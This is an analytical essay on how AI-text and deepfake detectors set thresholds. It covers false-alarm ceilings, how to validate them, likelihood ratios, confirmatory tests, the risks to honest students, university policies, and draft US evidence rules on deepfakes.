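GPTZero's jump from 2.9% to 100% probably comes from how it scores passages. Its false-alarm rate was 0.71%, about 14 passages, at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, so those passages must have scored close to the maximum. Only a threshold that flagged nothing could then bring the rate under 0.5%.

This collection is too small to test the strictest cap, 0.01%, properly. One false alarm in 1,992 passages is already 0.05%, the rate Pangram and OriginalityAI had under that cap. The researchers also seem to have set and checked the caps on the same passages, which makes the caps easier to meet than they would be on new passages.

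### An honest person's risk

The moral argument is that an honest person's risk of accusation shouldn't rise because other people cheat. Suppose the operator of the detector that catches 80% of fakes at a 1% false-alarm rate instead sets its threshold to minimise total errors. An honest student then has a 0.6% chance of being flagged in a class where 5% of essays are AI-written, and a 13% chance in a class where 80% are, even if the student's essay is the same. A fixed ceiling keeps the risk the same in both classes. It also prevents people from causing a platform to flag more genuine videos by flooding it with fakes.

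In *Profile Evidence, Fairness, and the Risks of Mistaken Convictions*, the legal philosophers Di Bello and O'Neil make a version of this argument against profile evidence, which is evidence that a defendant belongs to a group in which the crime is common. They object to it even when the statistics are sound and the jury is unprejudiced, because they think it violates a right to "equal protection", under which an innocent defendant should not face a higher risk of mistaken conviction, judged in advance, than other innocent defendants on similar charges. They think eyewitness, trace and motive evidence don't violate this right. Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi (2024) apply the idea to classification algorithms in *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness*. A threshold that falls as cheating spreads looks much like profile evidence, because classmates' conduct counts against the honest student.

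Trials are an imperfect model for content moderation, and the principle is disputed even for trials. *Profiling vs. Case-specific Evidence* (2026) lists Di Bello and O'Neil's argument among several moral and policy objections to profile evidence, and notes that other scholars want to reconsider the resistance to such evidence. Missed fakes also have victims, such as a customer whose account a scammer empties using a cloned voice. Under a fixed ceiling, the risk of becoming a victim rises as fakes become more common.

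A ceiling also equalises risk only if the detector makes errors equally often on everyone. In 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI tested three detectors on 495 human-written passages from before 2022. Originality.ai wrongly flagged 4% of the passages overall, but 10% of the fiction, 1% of the blog posts and 1% of the scientific writing. Schnell recounts a much worse case from 2023, when Weixin Liang and colleagues found that seven detectors flagged, on average, 61.3% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers. The newer admissions study, *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, found no such gap for international applicants or for those who took an English test. To equalise risk, an operator would have to check the ceiling separately for each kind of writer and each kind of text.

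### Checking a ceiling without knowing the prevalence

A fixed ceiling is practical because a tester can check it with real items alone, without estimating how many fakes are in circulation. For text, the tester can use writing from before ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. Ozaman collected 3,811 such passages in Kazakh, including student essays. Such collections need cleaning, though. When Ozaman, a native speaker, reread a fresh sample of 52, only 33 were sound, and most of the others were cut off or read like translations.

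A tester can calculate the false-alarm rate of a watermark test. A watermark is a hidden signal that a generator puts into its own output. In a common design for text, a secret key splits the vocabulary in half before each word, and the generator favours the "green" half. Someone who writes without the key will pick green words about half the time by chance. In 200 words, the expected number is 100, with a standard deviation of about 7. A test that flags texts with 117 or more green words therefore has a false-alarm rate of just under 1%, and one that flags 123 or more has a rate below 0.1%. The tester can calculate these figures because the randomness comes from the key, not the writer. Repeated phrases make the calculation wrong unless the test counts them only once. The test only detects text from generators that carry the watermark.

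A learned classifier has no such formula. Its false-alarm rate depends on how it scores human writing, and nobody can write down the distribution of human writing, so the tester has to estimate the rate from a sample.

### Setting the ceiling and verifying it

The operator usually scores real items held out of training and sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of those scores. With 1,000 real items, ten score above the threshold.

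A threshold set at the sample percentile breaks the ceiling about half the time, because the sample percentile is as likely to fall below the true one as above it. Tong, Feng and Li (2016) showed this in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* by simulating 1,000 datasets, each with about 500 items in the protected class, and setting a 5% ceiling on each. Only around half of the thresholds kept the true false-alarm rate under 5%. Ozaman set a 1% threshold on 391 human passages and calculated that the true false-alarm rate of such a threshold lies between 0.4% and 2.6% in 95% of samples, with an average of 1.3%.

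Tong and colleagues' remedy is to leave a margin. If a threshold's true false-alarm rate were exactly α, the number of real items above it would follow a binomial distribution. The operator therefore allows only as many flags on the sample as would be improbable, at say 5%, if the true rate were α or higher. The strictest choice is to allow none, so there is a smallest usable sample:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − α)

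For a 5% ceiling this gives 59 real items. A 1% ceiling needs 299 and a 0.1% ceiling needs 2,995. These are minimums, and samples this small make the detector miss more fakes because the threshold has to sit at the highest score in the sample. The next table shows how much larger samples help the detector that catches 80% of fakes at exactly 1% false alarms, assuming scores follow the two bell curves.

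| Known-real items | Flags allowed, 1% ceiling | Typical hit rate | Flags allowed, 0.1% ceiling | Typical hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 63% | sample too small | – |
| 1,000 | 4 | 72% | sample too small | – |
| 2,995 | 20 | 76% | 0 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 83 | 78% | 4 | 44% |
| unlimited | 1% | 80% | 0.1% | 53% |

The commercial detectors Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of Epoch AI's 495 human passages. By the same arithmetic, that result supports a ceiling of about 0.6% on false accusations, but not one of 0.1%. Even 0.6% is optimistic, because the passages came from 99 authors, five each. If a detector's errors depend entirely on the author, the passages provide only 99 independent tests, which support a ceiling of 3%.

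*Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) used a larger sample. Pangram flagged one of 5,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT, a false-alarm rate of 0.02%, with a 95% confidence interval extending to 0.11%. False alarms matter because institutions act on Pangram's results. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, used it in 2026 to screen its position paper track and rejected 178 papers without review, 18.4% of the total, which implies about 970 submissions. If all of them had been honest, a 1% false-alarm rate would have produced about ten wrongful rejections, and a 0.11% rate about one. The false-alarm rate may be different for position papers than for abstracts, however.

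Before setting a ceiling on false accusations, someone has to decide what counts as real. Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, recorded 99 people as they wrote, sometimes with a chatbot's help, and labelled a text AI-generated if a chatbot had produced at least half of it. By that standard, and with "mixed" verdicts counted as AI, GPTZero had a false-alarm rate of 11.5% and Pangram 15.5%. Many of the falsely flagged texts presumably contained some AI writing, and a university that forbids all AI help would count those as correct detections.

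### Sentences, essays and applicants

A ceiling also needs a unit, such as the document or the sentence. In *Understanding the false positive rate for sentences of our AI writing detection* (2023), Chechitelli, then chief product officer of the essay-checking company Turnitin, reported a false-alarm rate of under 1% for whole documents, provided the software judged at least 20% of the document to be AI-written, and around 4% for single sentences. She described the 4% as the likelihood that a highlighted sentence was written by a human. This is the base-rate fallacy again, because a false-alarm rate is the share of human-written sentences that the software highlights.

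The admissions-essay study shows how much the unit matters. It covered 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy from 2020 to 2025, each with five essays of 250 to 500 words. The programme forbade AI writing but did not screen for it, so the detector's flags had no consequences. The 2022 deadline fell one day after ChatGPT's release, and the researchers treated all essays up to then as human-written. They first removed headers and essay questions, which alone changed the labels of 1,015 essays, 865 of them from AI to something else.

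On the essays from 2020 to 2022, GPTZero's confident "AI" label was wrong for 0.1% to 0.3% of essays, depending on the year, and 0.5% to 1.4% of applicants had at least one essay flagged. Counting "mixed" and less confident labels as well raised these rates to 1.0% to 1.6% of essays and 4.7% to 6.8% of applicants. For Pangram, adding "mixed" raised the share of wrongly flagged applicants from at most 0.5% to as much as 11.9%.

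The researchers kept only labels with an average false-positive rate per applicant below 1%. Only GPTZero's confident "AI" (0.8%) and Pangram's "AI" (0.3%) qualified. In effect, this was a policy cap on false accusations per person. GPTZero's strict label flagged 56% of applicants in 2025 for at least one AI-written essay, and the loosest label flagged 76%. The extra flags aren't all errors, since some applicants will have used AI for part of an essay, which the rules also forbade.

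In these figures, errors on one applicant's essays are roughly independent. If they were fully independent, an error rate of 1.6% per essay would give a 7.7% chance of at least one error in five essays, and the observed rate was 6.8%. Pangram's 2.8% per essay would give 13.2%, and the observed rate was 11.9%. The observed rates are slightly lower because the errors cluster a little on particular applicants.

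The risk of a false accusation grows much larger over a degree. If errors are independent, a student who submits 40 honest essays to a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate has a 33% chance (1 − 0.99⁴⁰) of being flagged at least once. Among 1,000 such students, about 330 would be flagged at some point. Running several detectors on one text has a similar effect. Requiring two flags over the degree would cut the risk to about 6%, though if a student's plain style caused the first flag, it may well cause the second.

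Anyone who accepts the moral argument should probably want the ceiling set per person, since the student bears the risk of a false accusation. Holding that risk at 1% per student over 40 essays would require a ceiling of about 0.025% per essay. Verifying this takes nearly 12,000 known-human essays without a single flag, which few institutions could manage themselves.

### When fakes are rare and when they are common

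A ceiling limits how many honest people are flagged, but it doesn't make each flag reliable. At a 1% false-alarm rate, most flags are wrong if only one item in a hundred is fake, as the 10,000-item table showed. With a 1% ceiling, Ozaman's best detector that needed no training on Kazakh examples caught about half the AI passages. If 5% of submissions were AI-written, about a quarter of its flags would fall on honest writers. Uncapped detectors do far worse. For one public detector at its default threshold, the figure is 93%. But a school that punished every flag from the capped detector would still punish many innocent students, and their share of those punished would grow as cheating became rarer. The ceiling therefore protects honest students only if a flag starts an inquiry and an accusation needs other evidence to support it.

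As fakes become more common, the number of misses grows, even with very good detectors. Pangram and GPTZero made no false alarms in Epoch AI's test, but they missed about a tenth of the AI passages that imitated a particular author's style and about a quarter of those in scientific writing. If 90% of a stream were such style imitations, nearly half of what passed as real would be fake. Detectors can miss a much larger share of text from new language models, because a ceiling on false accusations doesn't limit misses.

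A fixed threshold implies a different weighting of the two errors at each prevalence. For the detector with 80% hits and 1% false alarms, a false alarm counts as about ten times as bad as a miss if half the items are fake, and about 95 times as bad if 90% are. If 1% are fake, it counts as only about a tenth as bad, which hardly anyone who favours a ceiling would accept. So when fakes are rare, the ceiling is too lenient by its supporters' own values. They can fix this by treating α as a maximum and setting a stricter threshold when fakes are rare, but then the threshold depends on prevalence in those cases.

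The value of α is a further weakness, because 1% is a convention with no theory behind it. Tong and colleagues show how to choose α from data, using predictions of state-led mass killings. They cap the rate of failing to foresee a killing, and suggest a cap of 20% for analysts who want the other error rate to be no higher than 40%. Anyone who picks a ceiling by looking at its effect on the other error is weighing the harms of the two errors, and it isn't obvious why they should do so only once when fakes may become more common. The best answer is the moral one, that honest people should know their risk in advance and that it shouldn't depend on what others do. That is a good answer where a flag can ruin someone, but it has little force where a flag only adds a label or prompts a second look.

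### What a ceiling asks of human raters

Human raters would have to meet the same ceiling, and few would catch many fakes under it. The admissions study asked five officers to judge 100 essays, half of them AI-written according to GPTZero. One officer rated only 60. The area under their ROC curve was 0.70, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.74. They would catch about 6% of the AI essays at a 1% false-alarm rate and 18% at 5%.

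Verifying that a rater meets the ceiling is just as hard. None of the officers saw more than 50 human essays, which is too few to confirm even a 5% ceiling for one person. Confirming a 1% ceiling would take at least 299 human essays per rater, with none wrongly flagged as AI. One officer gave nearly every essay the second-lowest rating for AI likelihood, and so would meet almost any ceiling but catch almost no AI essays.

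Raters also act on suspicions without making a formal accusation. The officers gave lower quality marks to essays they thought were AI-written, even after adjustment for the essay's measured quality and whether GPTZero had classed it as AI. An honest applicant whose essay sounded like a chatbot's would have lost marks too, and a ceiling on false accusations would not have counted that harm. In the real admissions rounds of 2023 and 2024, each AI-flagged essay was associated with a 1.5-point drop in the chance of admission after adjustment for about 400 other characteristics, although the office had no procedure for detecting or punishing AI use.

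## The case against a single pass-or-fail threshold

Whether the threshold moves with prevalence or is set to cap false accusations, every item still either passes or fails. Some critics, mostly from forensic science and medicine, want the detector to report how strong the evidence is and leave whoever has to act on it to weigh prevalence and the consequences of errors. Others go further and argue that a score, however well reported, should never be the basis for accusing a person.

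### Reporting the strength of the evidence

A pass-or-fail threshold discards much of what the detector has measured. For the detector that catches 80% of fakes at a 1% false-alarm rate, flagged items have an average likelihood ratio of 80, which gives each a 45% chance of being fake at 1% prevalence if the flag is all we know. If the two bell curves hold, an item just above the threshold has a ratio of about 10 and a 10% chance of being fake, while an item at the peak of the fakes' curve has a ratio of about 150 and a 60% chance. An item just below the threshold is almost as likely to be fake as one just above it, but it passes as real.

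Forensic scientists therefore report the likelihood ratio itself. *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* (Negroni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defends this practice with the cost rule, in which the examiner supplies the evidence and the court sets the threshold from prior odds and costs. *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) divides the work in the same way, with the judge or jury multiplying their own prior odds by the expert's ratio. A ratio of 10 on a phone call means about a 1% chance that the call is fake in a call centre where one call in 1,074 is fake, and a 91% chance where half are.

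Negroni and colleagues built a speech detector on this principle. Its five small models each look for one flaw of synthetic speech, such as an over-smoothed spectrum or an inconsistent pitch. They trained each model on real recordings with that flaw inserted, converted its output into a log-likelihood ratio, and added the five ratios together. A user can see which flaw contributed most to the result. The addition is valid only if the flaws occur independently within real speech and within fakes.

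A ratio also compares only the two hypotheses it was computed for. In *Same Speaker, Not Human*, Malinka, Firc and colleagues (2026) asked a practising Czech voice examiner to compare 20 recordings with known samples of the same speakers. The examiner's software returned a ratio for "same speaker" against "different speaker". Four genuine recordings had ratios from 3.1 to 388. Two of four full clones from a commercial voice generator fell inside that range, at 32.7 and 14.9, and the examiner raised no suspicion of synthesis about either, despite being instructed to consider it. A good clone should score well on that comparison. Testing whether a human spoke at all requires a separate ratio, which the examiner's routine did not include.

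The main practical objection is that teachers and moderators are not forensic scientists. Schnell points out that a figure such as "98% AI-generated" could be a share of sentences, a percentile or a rescaled score, and most readers will take it for the chance that the student cheated. They may also misunderstand a bare ratio of 80. *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* finds little agreement on how experts should convey such a ratio, even in court.

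### Dismiss, test further or act

Two physicians, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, gave the standard account of decisions with a middle option in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (1980). A doctor who suspects a disease can do nothing, order a test or start treatment. They showed that this calls for two thresholds on the probability of disease, with testing worthwhile between them. For fakes, let q be the chance that an item is fake, Cf the cost of acting against a real item and Cm the cost of missing a fake. A further test has hit rate H, false-alarm rate F and its own cost, t. Testing beats dismissing when

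q > (F × Cf + t) / (F × Cf + H × Cm)

and acting at once beats testing when

q > [(1 − F) × Cf − t] / [(1 − F) × Cf + (1 − H) × Cm]

Suppose that acting against a real item is nine times as bad as missing a fake, so that a single cut-off would be a 90% chance that the item is fake. Suppose also that a second, independent test is as accurate as the first detector, and that running it is a fiftieth as bad as a miss. The operator should then drop the matter if the chance is below 12%, run the second test if it is between 12% and 98%, and act if it is above 98%. The right response to a flag from the first detector therefore depends on prevalence. If one item in a thousand is fake, a flagged item has a 7% chance of being fake, and the operator should drop the matter. At a prevalence of 1% or 10%, the operator should run the second test. At 50%, the chance is 98.8%, and the operator can act.

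If a second detector also flags the item that had a 45% chance of being fake, that chance rises to about 98%. But both detectors must catch the fake, so the hit rate falls from 80% to 64%. In 10,000 items of which 100 are fake, the pair flags 64 fakes and about one real item, while the first detector alone flags 80 fakes and 99 real items. Raising the first detector's threshold until it made as few false alarms as the pair would cut its hit rate to about 29%, so adding a second detector is a much better way to increase certainty. Multiplying the two detectors' exact likelihood ratios for each item and setting one threshold on the product, instead of requiring two flags, would catch about 78% of fakes with equally few false alarms.

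The middle option has a drawback that grows as the share of fakes rises. The next table sorts 10,000 items by the first detector's ratio for each, using the same two thresholds and assuming the bell curves hold.

| Prevalence | Act at once | Test further | Dismiss | Real items sent for testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15 | 140 | 9,845 | 0.8% |
| 10% | 390 | 980 | 8,630 | 5% |
| 50% | 3,320 | 2,450 | 4,230 | 16% |
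| 90% | 7,820 | 1,560 | 620 | 37% |

When half the items are fake, a quarter of the stream needs a second test. The complaint about equal protection also applies to the last column, because an honest person's chance of being investigated rises when more of the other people cheat. An investigation is milder than an accusation, but it is still a burden for a student who has to defend an essay written without help.

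HIV screening uses a confirmatory scheme. The World Health Organization wants at least 99% of positive diagnoses to be correct, using tests that catch at least 99% of infections and wrongly flag at most 2% of uninfected people. Where 5% of the people tested are infected, a positive result on two such tests, if they are independent, is correct 99.2% of the time. Where 1% are infected, that falls to 96%. The organisation's guidelines therefore used to ask for two consecutive positive tests where prevalence was at least 5%, and three elsewhere. In 2019 it advised countries to move to three as infections among those tested became rarer. People with conflicting results receive no diagnosis and are tested again two weeks later. The number of positives required for a diagnosis changed with prevalence, while each test's cut-off stayed the same.

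Scots criminal law similarly requires crucial facts to have support from a second, independent source. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) uses this rule as a model for deepfake forensics.

### Two tests that make the same mistakes

This arithmetic assumes that the tests are independent. After one flag, the value of a second test depends on how it treats the items that the first one flagged. Suppose that, among those items, it flags 90% of the fakes but also 30% of the real ones. Its likelihood ratio is then 3 instead of 80, and a second flag raises the chance that the item is fake from 45% to only 71%. If the second detector always repeats the first one's verdict, the chance stays at 45%.

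HIV laboratories can combine tests that respond to different things, such as antibodies and the virus's genetic material, but detectors of fakes often learn from similar data and react to similar surface features. In the 2023 test that Schnell recounts, all seven detectors wrongly flagged the same 18 of 91 essays by non-native speakers. Independent detectors with the same average false-alarm rate would have agreed on about three. Those detectors are obsolete, but two current ones, Pangram and GPTZero, also agree with each other well beyond chance.

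Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, found the same problem in images. They took 200 genuine photographs of the kind people submit in consumer and insurance disputes, had six image generators imitate each one, and asked four general-purpose AI models from late 2025 to judge them all. All four models missed the same 38.8% of the fakes and caught the same 27.4%. If their errors had been independent, those shares would have been 9.9% and 3.7%. Shared misses are a problem for an operator who relies on one model to catch what another lets through. They matter less to an operator who requires several flags before acting, because the models that catch a fake tend to catch it together. The study couldn't estimate the rate of shared false alarms, which is the important figure for false accusations, because no model flagged any of the 200 genuine photographs.

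People make different mistakes from the models, which suggests sending flagged items to a human reviewer. The 136 untrained participants in the same study called 65.4% of fakes synthetic, but also 35.8% of genuine photographs, so they were only 1.8 times as likely to say "fake" when the image was fake. If a detector has flagged an item at 1% prevalence, a human verdict of "fake" raises the chance that the item is fake from 45% to 60%, and a verdict of "real" lowers it to 30%. Neither result is close to either of the two thresholds, so an untrained reviewer provides only weak confirmation, even when their errors are independent of the detector's.

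### How good is a likelihood ratio?

A detector that reports ratios can report misleading ones, so forensic scientists grade the ratios themselves. According to *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (2026), the established measure in fields such as authorship and speaker comparison is the log-likelihood-ratio cost:

Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over fakes + average of log₂(1 + LR) over real items]

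Each item adds a penalty that is small when its ratio favors the correct answer and large when it strongly favors the wrong one. A fake with a ratio of 80 adds 0.02 to the total for fakes, while a real item with the same ratio adds 6.3 to the total for real items. A perfect system scores 0. A system that gives every item a ratio of 1 provides no information and scores 1, so a system that scores above 1 is worse than none.

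Reducing the detector's score to a pass-or-fail verdict roughly doubles its error on this measure, where lower is better. The detector with 80% hits and 1% false alarms gets 0.43 if it reports only its verdict, with the correct likelihood ratio for each of the two answers, and 0.21 if it reports the exact ratio for every item.

*The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (2025) describes how the cost splits into parts due to poor discrimination and poor calibration. In tests of *WeDefense*, the toolkit for fake audio, poor calibration accounted for most of the cost. The better of its two detectors had a cost of 1.279 on the ASVspoof 5 evaluation set, so a user would have done better to ignore it. Refitting its scores reduced the cost to 0.564. For the weaker detector, the cost fell from 5.919 to 0.914, which is only slightly better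 than ignoring the detector.

Established forensic methods reach lower figures. *Feature-Based Likelihood Ratios for Forensic Science* (2026) cites about 0.15 for matching glass fragments by their chemistry and 0.163 for comparing speakers. These are different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that fake-audio detectors are some way short of the standard courts are used to for likelihood ratios. A good figure holds only for material like the test material, which is why *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation* recommends validation data that resemble the conditions of the case as closely as possible.

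### Detectors that can leave an item undecided

Some detectors already allow a result between pass and fail. Google's detector for SynthID, its watermark for AI text, returns "watermarked", "not watermarked" or "uncertain", and the operator sets the two thresholds between them. Since 2024 Turnitin has shown an asterisk in place of any AI score from 1% to 19%, because false alarms are more common in that range. GPTZero's similar-looking "Mixed" label means that a text is classified as partly AI-written, not that the evidence is uncertain.

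Adding a middle category doesn't make weak evidence stronger. OpenAI's text classifier of January 2023 had five grades, from "very unlikely" to "likely" AI-generated, with "unclear" in the middle. It put 26% of AI texts and 9% of human texts in the top grade, so AI texts were only about three times as likely as human ones to get that grade. OpenAI withdrew the classifier that July because of its low accuracy. Tests by Jabarian and Imas and by Epoch AI showed that the best commercial detectors have since become far more accurate.

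General-purpose AI models rarely answer "unsure" when they have the option. In the photograph study by Tan and colleagues, people answered "unsure" on 5.4% of trials, mostly when the photograph was genuine, while the four models did so 9 times in 5,600. The models' stated confidence was no guide to their accuracy either. GPT-5.1 was right 65% of the time at confidence 5 out of 7, and 29% of the time at confidence 7. Yet when Tan and colleagues combined each model's answer and confidence into one score, three of the four models ranked fakes above genuine photographs more reliably than people did, so the scores contained information that the verdicts alone left out.

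Malinka and colleagues want the same restraint from voice examiners. They would have a laboratory report a recording's origin as inconclusive unless it has validated its detector on similar material and calibrated the score. Someone else must then decide how to act on an inconclusive result. A platform will probably leave the video up, and a suspicious teacher may treat an inconclusive result on an essay as partial evidence of cheating.

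### Should a score ever support an accusation?

Some critics want scores kept out of accusations altogether, even if reporting improves, partly because a finished text can show only so much. Schnell traces the steps from "this passage resembles AI writing" to "an AI produced it", then to "this student used AI", and finally to "this student broke the rules". Each step needs further evidence, and a detector can help with the first two at most, however low its false-alarm rate. A student may have come up with every idea in an essay but used a forbidden tool, or used a permitted tool that left traces throughout the prose.

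The case against a single threshold also rests on who gets caught. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had an AI model rewrite 642 published abstracts, then ran the rewrites through a commercial "humanizer", a program that disguises AI text. The detector Pangram missed 13% to 20% of the rewrites before they were disguised. Afterwards, Pangram and GPTZero each missed about 96% or more. The detectors also often flagged abstracts that the AI had only polished, so the researchers conclude that honest editing is more likely to be punished than deliberate evasion, and that a score should never be the only evidence of misconduct. They used abstracts rather than student essays and tested only one humanizer, though one that works is enough for a student with a strong motive to cheat.

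Several universities have acted on such doubts. Vanderbilt University switched off Turnitin's AI detector in August 2023. It had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin the year before, and calculated that a 1% false-alarm rate would have meant about 750 of them wrongly flagged. It also complained that Turnitin hadn't explained how the detector worked, and cited evidence of bias against non-native writers of English. Australian Catholic University dropped the same detector in March 2025 after finding it ineffective. The University of Cape Town stopped using Turnitin's AI scores in October 2025 because it considered them unreliable and damaging to trust between students and staff. Curtin University switched them off from January 2026 for similar reasons.

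Other bodies allow detectors but not as the only evidence. The Joint Council for Qualifications, which represents the main exam boards in the United Kingdom, tells teachers to weigh a detector's result with everything else they know about a student's work. Turnitin warns against using its score as the sole basis for action against a student. In 2025, Australia's higher-education regulator, the Tertiary Education Quality and Standards Agency, told universities that reliably detecting AI use was all but impossible and urged them to redesign their assessments. By contrast, NeurIPS rejected 178 papers in 2026 on the basis of Pangram's results.

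Vanderbilt's figure of 750 false flags depends on the detector's error rate, so the argument weakens as that rate falls. At the 0.02% that Nakajima and Mizuno measured for Pangram on scientific abstracts, 75,000 honest papers would produce about 15 false flags. Someone persuaded only by the figure of 750 should be willing to reconsider, at least for a detector whose error rate has a tested upper limit. Schnell's objection holds however accurate detectors become, but it is a stronger argument against treating a flag as proof than against using one to decide whose drafts to ask for.

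### What would replace the score

Most of the alternatives gather new evidence about how someone made the work. Karr and colleagues would have institutions look at drafts, revision histories, disclosures of AI use and the author's own explanation. Schnell gives a statistical argument for questioning the author. A finished essay is a fixed observation, and the overlap between human and AI writing limits what anyone can learn from it. An examiner can ask why the student chose an example, or how a new assumption would change the argument, and so pick questions that a student who understands the work will answer differently from one who doesn't. The best strategy for choosing questions in response to earlier answers is at least as informative as any fixed list, since the examiner can always ignore those answers.

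For images and recordings, the equivalent is a provenance record, such as the signed Content Credentials that a camera or editing program can attach to a file. A valid record can be strong evidence, although Schnell notes that a signature doesn't prove that the recorded history is true or complete. A missing record is almost no evidence that a photograph is fake. If 5% of genuine photographs carried credentials and no fakes did, their absence would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.05. Similarly, a missing AI watermark doesn't show that an image is genuine, because open generators can omit watermarks, and Tan and colleagues describe how repainting an image slightly with a second model removes them.

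Institutions can also study whole collections without accusing anyone. In 2024 Weixin Liang and colleagues estimated that language models had substantially altered between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in peer reviews for several AI conferences, without classifying any single review. A university that made a similar estimate for its essays could change the assignment, but it still couldn't tell a student whether a rival's prize-winning essay was genuine.

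### The replacements make errors too

Defenders of detectors reply that each of these methods has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, and that hardly anyone has measured them. The sources that recommend the methods support this. Karr and colleagues propose reviewing drafts but didn't test the idea. Malinka and colleagues describe a procedure for voice laboratories and note that they haven't evaluated its effectiveness. Schnell lists what can go wrong with an oral examination, including time pressure and verbal fluency, but gives no rate for any of these problems. A student can retype a chatbot's essay slowly enough to leave a plausible revision history, and an honest student who writes offline may have no history at all.

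The same arithmetic applies to oral questioning. Suppose that 90% of students who submitted AI essays couldn't explain them, and that 10% of honest students also froze. Students who submitted AI essays would then be 9 times as likely to fail the interview as honest students. If 1% of essays were AI-written and the interview were the only test, a student who failed it would have an 8% chance of having cheated. If a detector had already flagged the essay, the chance would be 88%. On these invented figures, the interview works much better as a second test than as a first one.

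People also make false accusations without a detector, probably more often than with one. Tan and colleagues' participants rejected 51.3% of genuine receipts, citing creases, warping and crooked text, which are common on real receipts. Expertise doesn't reliably prevent such errors. In a listening test by Malinka and colleagues, one forensic examiner called 11 of 16 genuine Czech sentences synthetic. The other got all 16 right but recognised only 4 of 16 sentences from the commercial voice cloner as synthetic. Neither was highly certain of any wrong answer, so asking how sure they were would have helped. If a university switches off its detector, its teachers will still suspect students, with no published error rate and no limit on how often they are wrong.

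A rule against using a score as the sole evidence can fail for a related reason. If the second piece of evidence is the opinion of a teacher who has already seen the detector's flag, the teacher may only be repeating the detector's verdict. To provide independent evidence, the teacher would have to form a view before learning the score.

### Disputed recordings in court

Courts have to guard against fakes that one side presents as genuine and genuine recordings that the other side dismisses as fake. Lawyers call the second possibility the "liar's dividend", because liars benefit when everyone knows that deepfakes exist. In the United States, the federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) has drafted a rule, 901(c), that deals with both in two steps. Parties who allege that generative AI fabricated an item must first produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to find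 that it did. If they do, the party offering the item must show that it is more likely than not authentic. Ordinarily the offering party needs only enough evidence to support a finding of authenticity, which a witness who recognises the voice can usually supply. The committee thinks recognition is not enough once there is real evidence of a deepfake, because someone who knows the voice may be fooled as well.

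The "more likely than not" standard is the 50% cut-off that the cost rule gives when both errors are equally bad. A detector's flag with a likelihood ratio of 80 would meet that standard if more than about 1.2% of comparable disputed recordings were fake. Nobody knows that share, and the share of fakes among all recordings can't be used instead, because lawyers choose which recordings to challenge.

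The flag would also have to be admissible. An expert who relies on a detector must already show that the method is reliable. A second draft rule, Rule 707, would apply the same standards to AI output offered without an expert, and would ordinarily require an expert. In its note to the draft, the committee tells judges to consider whether the system has been validated in circumstances similar to those of the case, which is close to what Malinka and colleagues ask of laboratories.

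Neither draft is in force. In May 2026 the committee decided not to seek public comment on them yet and to consult technical experts at its autumn meeting. It had found few cases, and in a survey of federal judges only 15 reported having dealt with a deepfake issue, out of 931 according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026). That October article also reports warnings from OpenAI and Meta that deepfakes could cause problems for US courts. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

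Judges already have some ways to reject vague claims that evidence is fake. According to Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges*, the survey suggests that an objection consisting only of the word "deepfake" would fail in most federal courtrooms. The committee cites an appeals court that upheld a decision to exclude a demonstration of how easily anyone can fake a text message, because nothing connected it to the messages in the case. It also cites a New York court that overturned a judgment for the defence after the defence lawyer had called the plaintiff's videos "manufactured" with no basis.

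The Canadian Judicial Council gives similar advice in non-binding guidance, which the lawyer Kyla Lee (2026) summarises in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*. It advises judges not to accept a claim of fakery merely because the technology exists, or to dismiss it out of hand, but to decide it on the rest of the evidence. In *R. v. Medow*, a 2025 Ontario case, the court accepted that deepfakes are improving but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage.

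*Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) proposes a threshold for the International Criminal Court to separate doubts about a particular item of evidence from general anxiety about technology. Beyond that threshold, the judges' assessment is a matter of degree. They may admit a video but give it little weight, or find it unreliable and convict on other evidence.

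## Whether a detector's error rates hold when the mix of real and fake changes

Both ways of choosing a threshold rely on error rates measured earlier. The cost rule applies a detector's old likelihood ratios at a new prevalence, and a fixed ceiling applies a cut-off that 1% of real items in an earlier sample exceeded. Both are safe if only the prevalence changes, which is called label shift. Medical researchers have checked this assumption for their own tests and found that it often fails.

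### The spectrum effect

In 1978 David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein pointed out that a clinical study can misjudge a test if it includes too narrow a range of ill or healthy people. Doctors now call this the spectrum effect. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, illustrate it with a simulated disease that, like diabetes, is defined by a cut-off on a continuous scale. The test measures the trait with some error, so it mostly misjudges people close to the cut-off. If the population's average rises, more people are ill, and more of the ill are far enough above the cut-off for the test to catch them. But more of the healthy are now just below it, where false alarms are most likely. In the simulation, the detection rate and the false alarm rate each varied by about 30 percentage points with the threshold fixed.

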